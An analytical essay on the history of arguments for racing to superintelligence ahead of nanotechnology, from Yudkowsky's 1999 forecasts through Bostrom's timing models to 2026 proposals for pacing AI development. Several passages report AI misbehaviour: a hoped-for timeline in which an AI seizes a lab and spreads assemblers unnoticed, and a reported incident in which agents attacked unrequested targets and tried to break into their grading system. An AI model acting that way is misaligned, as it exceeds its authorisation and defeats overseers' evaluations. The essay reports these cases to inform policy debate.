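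Yudkowsky had already had this argument with den Otter (1999), who wrote in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that the only acceptable Singularity was one in which you yourself became superintelligent. Den Otter argued that any other superintelligence would have you at its mercy, so a rational person should delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could be first, and he suggested moving to Mars in the meantime.

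Yudkowsky replied within hours. He argued that if only the first person to become superintelligent could be safe, each of six billion people had the same reason to sabotage everyone else, creating a "snake-pit". He put anyone's chance of winning at no better than one in a hundred, and said delay would also greatly increase the risk of a war that killed them all. He concluded that a person was more likely to get what they wanted by helping to build an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be friendly.

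This argument is good if war is close, but if it isn't, delaying a rival does much less harm. Den Otter thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger from nanotechnology and underestimated the danger from superintelligence. He compared the two to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". His ambition to be first would have made cooperation impossible, but his view of the relative dangers was closer to what Yudkowsky believes today than Yudkowsky's own view was then.

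### What the 30% estimate covered

In the same exchange, den Otter quoted the best-known estimate from this period, Yudkowsky's statement that "humanity has no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humanity, but he expected nanowar before 2015. Optimistically, he thought his own AI design might succeed by 2006, but nanowar could come as early as 2003. Burkhead (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes the same dates.

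The quoted sentence gives the chance of surviving every danger, and nanotechnology was not the only one that worried Yudkowsky. Elsewhere in the thread, he remarked that humanity could learn to live with military nanotechnology, get to the verge of building a seed AI, and then be wiped out by a comet. Later summaries have wrongly presented the sentence as a forecast of at least a 70% chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction.

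He was also unsure that people would survive the AI. Brown (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quotes him as calling our treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip". If "making it" included surviving the AI, a 30% chance of success is compatible with a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence and only a 40% chance of dying first from any other cause. If it meant only reaching superintelligence, the chance of dying first was at least 70%, and nanotechnology no doubt accounted for most of it. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving even without an early seed AI.

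### How the dates turned out

Every predicted date that has passed was wrong. There was no nanowar by 2015, and no seed AI surpassed humanity in 2020. The 95% range for nanotechnology ended in 2020, and there is still no assembler. In October 1999, under the heading *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky had posted a hoped-for timeline in which the Singularity occurred at 2 p.m. Eastern time on 8 January 2008. In *Major Technologies* he had expected the outcome, good or bad, to be settled by 2025, though he allowed that it might take until 2040.

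Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, counts as failures both the nanotechnology forecast and a prediction that Yudkowsky's team could develop general AI before 2010. The second judgment is a little harsh if it refers to the *Plan*. Yudkowsky announced 2010 as a target, assuming that work started soon, and the *Plan* says it is not the most likely date. But later in 2000 the Singularity Institute did forecast, on its website, that its AI would probably surpass human intelligence around 2008 or 2010.

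The nanotechnology forecast matters more for the history of the race because, as Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999, which is a good reason not to judge him too severely, but the forecast still shows how easily a few uncertain dates can make haste look necessary. The new investment probably misled him if he was counting programmes like the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which had little to do with assemblers.

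AI did get far ahead of nanotechnology, as he wanted. However, his institute never built a seed AI, and nanotechnology developed so slowly that there was no need to rush AI development.

### From haste to a halt

Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI as well as about nanotechnology. In December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really was moral, superintelligences could be relied on to do it. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain that superintelligence implied morality, since some very intelligent people are wicked. A month later, in *Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky (1999) suggested that objective morality might be the set of choices a superintelligence would make. He trusted the motives of the AI he was designing more than any human's because, he told the list that March, he knew how both worked.

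The "coinflip" remark suggests that Yudkowsky was less confident of a good outcome than this makes him sound. Perhaps he thought that a perfectly moral mind might still have no use for people. But he didn't yet think that taking more time over the AI would greatly improve the odds, so he still put speed first. In 2004, in a post to another mailing list, he wrote that he had been "so mistaken" in thinking that superintelligences would inevitably be benevolent.

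We can work out the effect of this change from the table above. Suppose that nanotechnology would be fatal if it came first, which is a little stronger than what Yudkowsky believed. An AI built in 2005, with an 88% chance of beating nanotechnology and a 50% chance of being friendly, gives a 44% chance of a good outcome. Waiting until 2020 for an AI certain to be friendly gives about 2%. Without the threat from nanotechnology, the 2005 AI gives 50% and the 2020 AI gives 100%. Yudkowsky could therefore reverse his advice without changing his method, once he believed that friendliness took a lot of work and that nanotechnology was not about to kill everyone.

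By 2025 Yudkowsky had reversed his position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. The *Plan* had recommended keeping copies of the project's work in several countries, so that the project could move to Australia or China if American law got in the way, and preparing to go underground if governments banned AI.

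His view of what a superintelligence could do changed much less. In his hoped-for timeline for 2008, the AI begins rewriting itself at nine in the morning, takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement at ten, and by eleven has spread assemblers unnoticed through the Earth's atmosphere. Someone who expected the AI to be hostile would read the same timeline as a description of the end of the world.

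### A satire on very small probabilities

Around the end of 2025, a satirist revived the 1999 argument and asked for money on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use careful calculation to do good. The satirist assumed that the future could contain 10⁵² lives and that rushing to build friendly AI has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them from nanotechnology, which gives an expected benefit of 10¹² lives. Using the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure of $3,000 to save a life, the satirist concluded that the world should spend up to $3 quadrillion, or an infinite amount if there is any chance that the number of future lives is infinite.

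The author then claimed at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of personally building friendly AI within ten or at most twenty years, on $1 million a year. The expected benefit is 10,000 lives, worth $30 million at the same price per life, which exceeds the project's cost of no more than $20 million. Anyone willing to act on probabilities this small would have to fund it, along with any number of similar requests.

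This objection to such reasoning is hard to answer. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10⁴⁸ from one of 1 in 10⁶⁰, and the grant might just as easily help to build a hostile AI. If that harm were slightly more likely than the benefit, then by the same calculation donors should pay the author to stop.

The best reply is that most arguments about dangerous technology don't depend on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that humanity would probably die, and that a fast AI project had a reasonable chance of preventing it. If he had been right, the case for acting would have been overwhelming even counting only the people then alive. His numbers were wrong but not tiny, and people who worry about AI today usually put the risk at several per cent or more. One commenter on the satire said that putting an informal guess into a formula can make it seem as reliable as the mathematics, a criticism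 that applies better to Yudkowsky's mistake. His own rule against acting on calculations that small changes could overturn would have ruled out the satirist's grant, but it couldn't protect him from estimates that were all wrong in the same direction.

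## The argument that superintelligence is safer first

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended on his dates, which turned out to be wrong. A few years later, Bostrom (2002) argued for the same order of arrival without giving any dates. *Existential Risks* surveyed the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%. He ranked the scenarios for sudden extinction roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

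He restated the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* the next year. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its risks whatever else happens.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well could remove the risk from nanotechnology, or at least greatly reduce it.
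3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, so if it came first, humanity would have to survive both.
4. Total risk is therefore lowest if superintelligence comes first.

Bostrom gave two reasons for the second premise. A superintelligence could advise governments on policy, and it could greatly speed up research on nanotechnology. Faster research would bring dangerous replicators sooner, but it would also shorten the time between the first of them and an adequate defence. Bostrom, like Drexler, was most worried about that period.

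Bostrom concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". These two aims conflict if care takes time, and he didn't say how much care to give up for speed. On his website, he now describes the 2003 paper as "cursory notes". But it is easy to put numbers into the argument and see how much haste it would justify.

### What haste is worth

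Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if people face it without a superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 30% chance of doing so. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology, so the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the total risk is 44%. Developing superintelligence first is safer by 14 percentage points, even though it is the more dangerous technology in this example.

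This means some recklessness can be worthwhile. If hurrying raised the AI risk from 30% to 40%, that would still be better than 44%. Above 44%, it would be better to take one's time and let nanotechnology come first.

However, this assumes that nanotechnology is certain to come first unless people hurry. Let *q* be the chance that it would. The total risk without hurrying is 0.30 + *q* × 0.2 × 0.7, and hurrying can reduce it by at most the second term.

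| Chance that nanotechnology would come first (*q*) | Total risk without hurrying | Most that hurrying can save |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 14 points |
| 50% | 37% | 7 points |
| 5% | 30.7% | 0.7 points |

If *q* is 5%, hurrying does more harm than good if it raises the AI risk by even one percentage point. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimates implied a *q* of about 98% if AI took until 2020, so on his figures it made sense to hurry a lot. If nanotechnology can only come as a product of advanced AI, *q* is zero and there is nothing to gain from hurrying.

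### If the premises are only partly true

A superintelligence might not remove all the risk from nanotechnology. Bostrom worried that its creators might build it to serve only themselves, and a state with an obedient superintelligence might use it to design nanotechnological weapons. If it removed only half of the 20% risk, the total risk with superintelligence first would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%. Developing superintelligence first would then lower the total risk by 7 percentage points instead of 14, and at a *q* of 5%, hurrying could lower it by no more than about a third of a point.

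On the other hand, nanotechnology might make superintelligence more dangerous. People might use the computers that molecular machinery would provide to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it well. Suppose this raised the AI risk from 30% to 40%. The total risk with nanotechnology first would then be 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%, and a hurried AI would be worth accepting at a risk of up to that level. But with a *q* of 5%, hurrying would still reduce the risk by only 1.1 percentage points.

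The argument also has an unstated premise, that superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it. If it came later, researchers would have more time to learn how to make it safe. Suppose nanotechnology is certain to come first unless people hurry to build superintelligence, but waiting would reduce the AI risk from 30% to 12.5%. With a 20% risk from nanotechnology, the total risk would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.875, or 30%, the same as with superintelligence first. Any further progress on safety would make it better to wait.

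That would take a lot of progress, but much less is needed if nanotechnology is unlikely to come first. If *q* is 5%, a delay that lowers the AI risk from 30% to 29% already brings the total down to 29.7%. The other changes affect how much haste is worth, but progress on safety can make haste a mistake even when hurrying adds no risk of its own.

### Differential technological development

Another way to get superintelligence first is to slow down nanotechnology. Bostrom doubted, for much the same reasons as Drexler, that a ban on it would work. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer may be good enough even if some people break it, but a single group that broke a nanotechnology ban and released destructive replicators could kill everyone. He thought people had more influence over how quickly each technology develops, and so possibly over which arrives first.

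He therefore proposed differential technological development, which would speed up beneficial technologies, especially protective ones, and slow dangerous ones. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He considered a technology neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country developed it and so gained an advantage over its potential enemies.

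Superintelligence is difficult to classify in this scheme. Bostrom thought it especially worth promoting because it could help against so many threats, but he also listed it as a possible cause of extinction. Whether speeding it up follows or violates the principle of differential technological development depends on the kind of calculation above. Slowing down nanotechnology fits the principle more easily, because it can let superintelligence arrive first without anyone rushing to build it.

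Bostrom also considered what to do if nanotechnology came first. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, that other laboratories were close behind, and that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet. He wanted a coalition of states to restrict the use of assemblers until defences were ready, and to put pressure on any state that refused to join. If persuasion failed, he thought the coalition should use force, including a pre-emptive strike on a country that had not attacked anyone. A successful coalition could make it much less dangerous for nanotechnology to come first than the example assumes. But trying to form one by force could start the war that Gubrud feared.

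### Risks that build up and risks of a single transition

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeated the argument for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology, but this time he acknowledged that the case for getting it sooner assumes that the risk from superintelligence stays the same over time. If that risk falls, he wrote, delay might be better even though it gives other disasters more time to happen, particularly if superintelligence is much more dangerous than the alternatives.

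Bostrom distinguished "state" risks from "step" risks. State risks accumulate for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. For example, the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth is twice as high over two centuries as over one. Step risks come from a single transition, and getting through it faster may not reduce the risk. Bostrom's example was a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord later called step risk "transition risk".

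Building the first superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. If many states have nanotechnology and nobody has a good defence, the world faces an accumulating risk, which a superintelligence could end. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the two kinds of risk. The accumulating risk has a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per year given that none has happened yet. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research increases the chance of a successful transition by a proportion greater than the hazard rate.

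For example, suppose that superintelligence would carry a 30% risk today, that research reduces this risk by a tenth each year, and that all other dangers together have a hazard rate of 1% a year. After a year's wait, the AI risk is 27%. Humanity's chance of surviving both the year and the transition is 0.99 × 0.73, or 72.3%, compared with 70% for going ahead immediately. Waiting a second year improves the odds again, but each year's research removes less risk than the year before. If the hazard rate is *h* and the AI risk falls continuously at a rate *r* (about 0.105 for a reduction of a tenth each year), it is best to stop waiting when the AI risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*).

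| Hazard rate from other dangers | AI risk at which to go ahead | Wait, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 33 years |
| 1% a year | 8.7% | 12 years |
| 2.5% a year | 19% | 4 years |
| 5% a year | 32% | none |

The timing of the 20% risk from nanotechnology now matters. If the risk is spread evenly over the next twenty years, the hazard rate is about 1% a year, but over two centuries it is only about 0.1%. Going ahead immediately would make sense in this example only if the other dangers were extreme. A hazard rate of 5% a year means a nearly two-in-three chance of disaster within twenty years.

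Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be rational for humanity. The table shows that even when hazard rates are low, waiting for the AI risk to reach zero is a mistake, because the last reductions take so long.

Bostrom thought in 2014 that the risks that accumulate before superintelligence were small compared with the risks of the transition itself. Kenzi Amodei disagreed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. She argued that something must stop nearly every planet from producing a civilisation that spreads among the stars, because astronomers can see a vast number of stars but no sign of such a civilisation. The obstacle is probably not hostile superintelligence, because we would presumably see that spreading through space too. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, it more likely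 comes before superintelligence, so waiting would be more dangerous than Bostrom thought.

This is fairly weak evidence for a high hazard rate, because we may well have already passed the obstacle. Life may rarely begin, for instance, or rarely get beyond single cells. A participant in the reading group also pointed out that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to destroy almost every civilisation.

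### When one technology brings another

Trying to change the order in which technologies arrive can also go wrong when developing one reliably leads to another, either because the second is a necessary step towards the first or because it is an obvious next step. Bostrom called this a technology coupling. Speeding up a safe technology may then produce a dangerous one as well.

His main example is brain emulation, or uploading, in which researchers would scan a brain in great detail and run a model of it on a computer. In 2002, Bostrom had mentioned it as the main possible exception to his argument for developing superintelligence first. Nanotechnology would make emulation much easier, so people who thought superintelligence should develop from human minds might have a reason to want nanotechnology first.

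In his 2014 book, Bostrom examined whether emulations would be safer than AI. We know a lot about how people behave, and an emulation would start with a person's values. But nobody knows how modified emulations would behave, and human values aren't always good. A copy might also be good enough to do profitable work without being accurate enough to preserve the person's values. Another hope was that progress from emulations to superintelligence would be slower, giving people longer to respond, but Bostrom wasn't sure it would be. In 2002 he had described an upload that repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it can take over the world.

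A further problem is that someone could use what emulation research reveals about how brains work to build an AI that borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person. Bostrom called this "neuromorphic" AI and thought it would probably be a bad result. It might arrive before the first emulation, and it would lack the human values that made emulation attractive.

Even if emulation succeeded first, people would probably go on to build AI, so there would be a second transition to survive. That second transition might be safer than building AI directly, because emulated people could think faster, and perhaps better, than anyone does now. The group that developed emulation might also have a big enough lead to work on AI without much competition.

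Suppose that building AI directly carries a 30% risk, emulation carries a 5% risk, and AI built later with the help of emulations carries a 20% risk. The total risk with emulation first is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%, which is lower than the risk of building AI directly. But if there is an even chance that emulation research produces neuromorphic AI first, with a risk of 40%, the average risk rises to 32%, which is higher than the risk of building AI directly. In this example, promoting emulation is a mistake whenever the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first is above 37.5%.

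Bostrom thought that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its effect on total risk was unclear once he included the second transition. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for someone pessimistic about people learning to control AI directly and less worried about neuromorphic AI.

He was more definite about computer hardware, concluding that faster progress was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects. Better hardware would bring superintelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding. It would also help small projects, which he expected to be less careful, compete with large ones. Since nanotechnology could improve hardware, this is another reason to be wary of it, even if nobody uses it to make a weapon.

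### What Bostrom concludes in 2026

Bostrom returned to the question of when to build superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In this paper, the main drawback of waiting is that about 170,000 people die each day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Unlike his earlier work, the paper does not discuss nanotechnology as a danger.

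He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

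That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety research continues, the answer is less extreme. The problem is then much like the one in the last table, except that a person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes replaces the hazard rate for humanity. If the AI risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about four and a half years, after which the risk is still 19%. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival and put the other dangers to it at 0.1% a year would wait 33 years.

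This difference explains much of the paper's apparent preference for speed. Humanity will probably still exist after a 33-year wait, but an individual will quite possibly be dead. Binder had likewise found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks from AI than would be rational for humanity.

The tables in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best wait depends heavily on the assumptions. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If people care 3% less about each successive year, it rises to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life are then worth less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best not to wait at all. If people also dislike gambling with the years they already have, as most do, the best wait is 1.1 years. Very long waits are best only when the initial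 risk is very high and safety research is slow but still useful.

Bostrom then distinguishes between reaching AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, and using it on a large scale. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI as soon as possible and then wait 1.3 years before using it on a large scale. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

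The plan depends on the pause, which would cut the risk from 20% to about 10%, slightly less than the 12% that would remain after five years of ordinary research with no pause. If people hurried to AGI and then couldn't pause, they would face the full 20%. Bostrom admits that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors, if anyone is clearly ahead at all. A company that stopped for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead, so the plan seems to need either a much larger lead or an agreement. The burst of safety progress is also an assumption in his model, although a reasonable one.

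Bostrom says that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. For example, it could drive research into secret military programmes, or come so early that nobody would agree to another one when it was needed. Some readers have still taken the paper as a recommendation. Clark (2026) summarised its message as "we should go for it" in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter about AI research. Haggstrom, a statistician who had praised Bostrom's 2014 book as a possible "alarm bell", called the paper an argument for accelerating AI in *Full Speed Ahead*, and he finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

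In what appears to be his reply to a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse this view overall. He had also planned to analyse what timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival, but left this for later work that he says may never get done. That analysis could give a very different answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if future people count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in extinction risk.

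Even for existing people, the case for hurrying would weaken if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, most of them could expect to be alive in fifty years, and it might make sense to wait that long for a much safer AI. Research on ageing would then be a protective technology, since it would give people less reason to take risks with AI.

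## Give up the technology, win the race, or slow it together

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can choose when to build superintelligence, but in a race, a developer who waits may let a rival decide. Some have concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies. Others want a responsible developer to take and keep the lead. In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked the whole industry to slow down together.

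### Giving up the technology

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. By robotics, Joy meant machines that might become more intelligent than people. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, dated his worries to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The Register (2000) called the essay "scary stuff" and complained that sensationalists had pounced on its quotation from the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski.

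One of Joy's reasons was that a self-replicating machine or microbe can go on doing harm long after its maker has lost control of it, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also worried that, unlike nuclear weapons, the newer technologies would mostly require knowledge, putting disasters "within the reach of individuals or small groups". A small group with nothing to lose would be much harder to deter than Gubrud's rival states, which might hesitate to attack for fear of losing their cities.

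Joy blamed commerce for the haste. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and the war was at least some excuse for rushing the Manhattan Project. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, under constant pressure from competitors and with nobody in charge overall.

"The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", Joy wrote. He meant limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge as well as the making of certain machines. He had no faith in Drexler's active shield, which he thought might attack the biosphere as a faulty immune system attacks the body. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons are hard to develop but easy to copy, so by developing them the country would have created a threat to itself. To verify a wider ban, Joy wanted inspections like those for existing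 weapons treaties, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to do dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

The American decision to give up biological weapons is a weaker precedent than it seems. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The American decision was still sensible, because a country with nuclear weapons has little need for biological ones. AI and nanotechnology would be much harder to give up, since they could be useful for almost everything.

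The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made this point in 1993, in the essay that popularised the idea of a technological singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so attractive that outlawing the advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Each advance would therefore create a new temptation to break a ban. Vinge's argument is strongest where breaking a ban brings a quick advantage. Bans on human cloning have held fairly well, but a country that broke them would gain very little.

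Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October. He thought these technologies were inevitable and wanted ethical guidelines and oversight for them. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would acquire the expertise while those who might have built defences fell behind. His example was computer viruses. They copy themselves and anyone can write one, but defences have mostly kept up with them, and nobody suggests giving up computers.

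One objection is that a computer virus rarely kills anyone, whereas a single failure to stop a self-copying organism might be irreversible. Kurzweil answered that people release computer viruses more readily, and defenders take them less seriously, because the viruses are not deadly. That may be true, but it would take only one person willing to release something deadly.

Kurzweil did accept a narrow form of relinquishment. He supported Foresight Institute guidelines against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Following them would deal with grey goo with little sacrifice, but it would do nothing about an arms race, because desktop factories would still be legal.

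Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, was ruder. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he admired Joy's courage but complained of his "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on future technologies. He also thought that relinquishment was unrealistic and would weaken the people who obeyed it. He and Kurzweil needed to show only that this ban would fail against the people it was most meant to stop, not that every ban fails. Such a failure is quite likely with technologies that fit in a small laboratory.

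### Winning the race

If somebody will build a dangerous technology whatever the law says, it may seem best for the right people to build it first. Drexler's leading force was an early version of this idea. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, revived it for AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence, partly because he feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.

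Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would leave time for safety work. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage and responds to it. A country two years ahead can stop for almost two years and still finish first, but a one-week lead leaves almost no time to stop. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead on extra safety work at the most dangerous time, when AI was rapidly improving itself. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

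How much a lead can improve safety depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A developer that uses a two-year lead for safety research reduces the risk to 24%, while one with a three-month lead reduces it only to 29%.

Now suppose that racing to build a two-year lead made everyone careless and raised the starting risk to 40%. Two years of research would bring it down to 32%, which is higher than if nobody had raced or paused. But if research went much faster once researchers had a very powerful system to study, removing a third of the remaining risk each year, the same two years would bring 40% down to 18%. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on research going about this fast and on the leader actually stopping.

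President Trump made the political case for winning the race in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep America's lead over China and told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI.

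Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation, without saying what kind, and said that winning would help to address the dangers. Aschenbrenner's position sounds similar, but he valued a lead partly because the United States could give it up by slowing down to work on safety. Trump did not mention doing this, and a lead gives no extra time for safety unless the leader is willing to slow down.

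### Three ways for a race to go wrong

Rendall and his co-authors think a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three risks: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win the race, and a country that chooses to race might not win. If racing persuades China to race as well, the United States might end up with a smaller lead than it started with.

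The argument about war closely resembles Gubrud's about nanotechnology. Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so rivals might misjudge each other's strength, or strike early for fear of losing their nuclear deterrent. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a state falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. Taiwan makes all this worse, because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and China claims it.

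Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Most politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over what it was doing in its data centres. War would be more plausible if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war over a smaller change in the balance of power than such an AI would bring.

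The third risk is that a country that wins a race to superintelligence may not be able to control it. This has no close parallel in older arms races, since the winner of a nuclear arms race still controls its bombs. Rendall and his co-authors say that unsafe AI is quicker and easier to build than safe AI, so a race favours whoever takes less care. A race would also make research more secret and prevent rivals from working on safety together. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. The total risk grows when several powers do this. If three of them each run an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, the total is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

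They reply that Aschenbrenner's plan needs too many things to go right. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States pulled ahead, just as Drexler's plan relied on the enemy not attacking first. The Americans would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting their terms, or disarm and overthrow its government without unbearable losses. They would also have to care about safety once they were ahead, and the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator at home.

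The paper suggests that the United States and China may not be racing to superintelligence yet. China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to get there first, and neither side has the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has also loosened its restrictions on selling powerful chips to China. If there is no race yet, American politicians who announce one could start it. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and Chinese companies could come close to superintelligence through ordinary commercial competition without the Chinese government having decided to race for it.

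The paper recommends sharing safety research, even if rivals can agree on nothing else. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have been bad for Americans too. Even a country determined to win could follow this advice. But methods for making AI do what its owners want may also make it more useful, so a government might prefer to keep them to itself.

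### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the two or three leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models enough for safety work to keep up. They would keep training models but take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei said two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was an attack in July by a large group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar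 group could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thought that slowing down would have been pointless in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying their safety was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, which makes them worth studying. Amodei believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Bostrom likewise expected safety research to go fastest once researchers had the real system in front of them. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

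1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside experts roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks.
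3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The second has a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce, and an agreement to delay better products can look similar. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages leading companies from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause raises the problem most sharply. Amodei wants an exemption. For the third step, he describes four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express.

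AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests one way to set the speed of AI development. Each company would have to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research, and the government would adjust the minimum as it measured how capable the models had become. Auditors would check the share. Because safety research is often hard to distinguish from research that makes a model more powerful, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from this share. A company that used it to make its models more powerful would then be giving its competitors the same advances.

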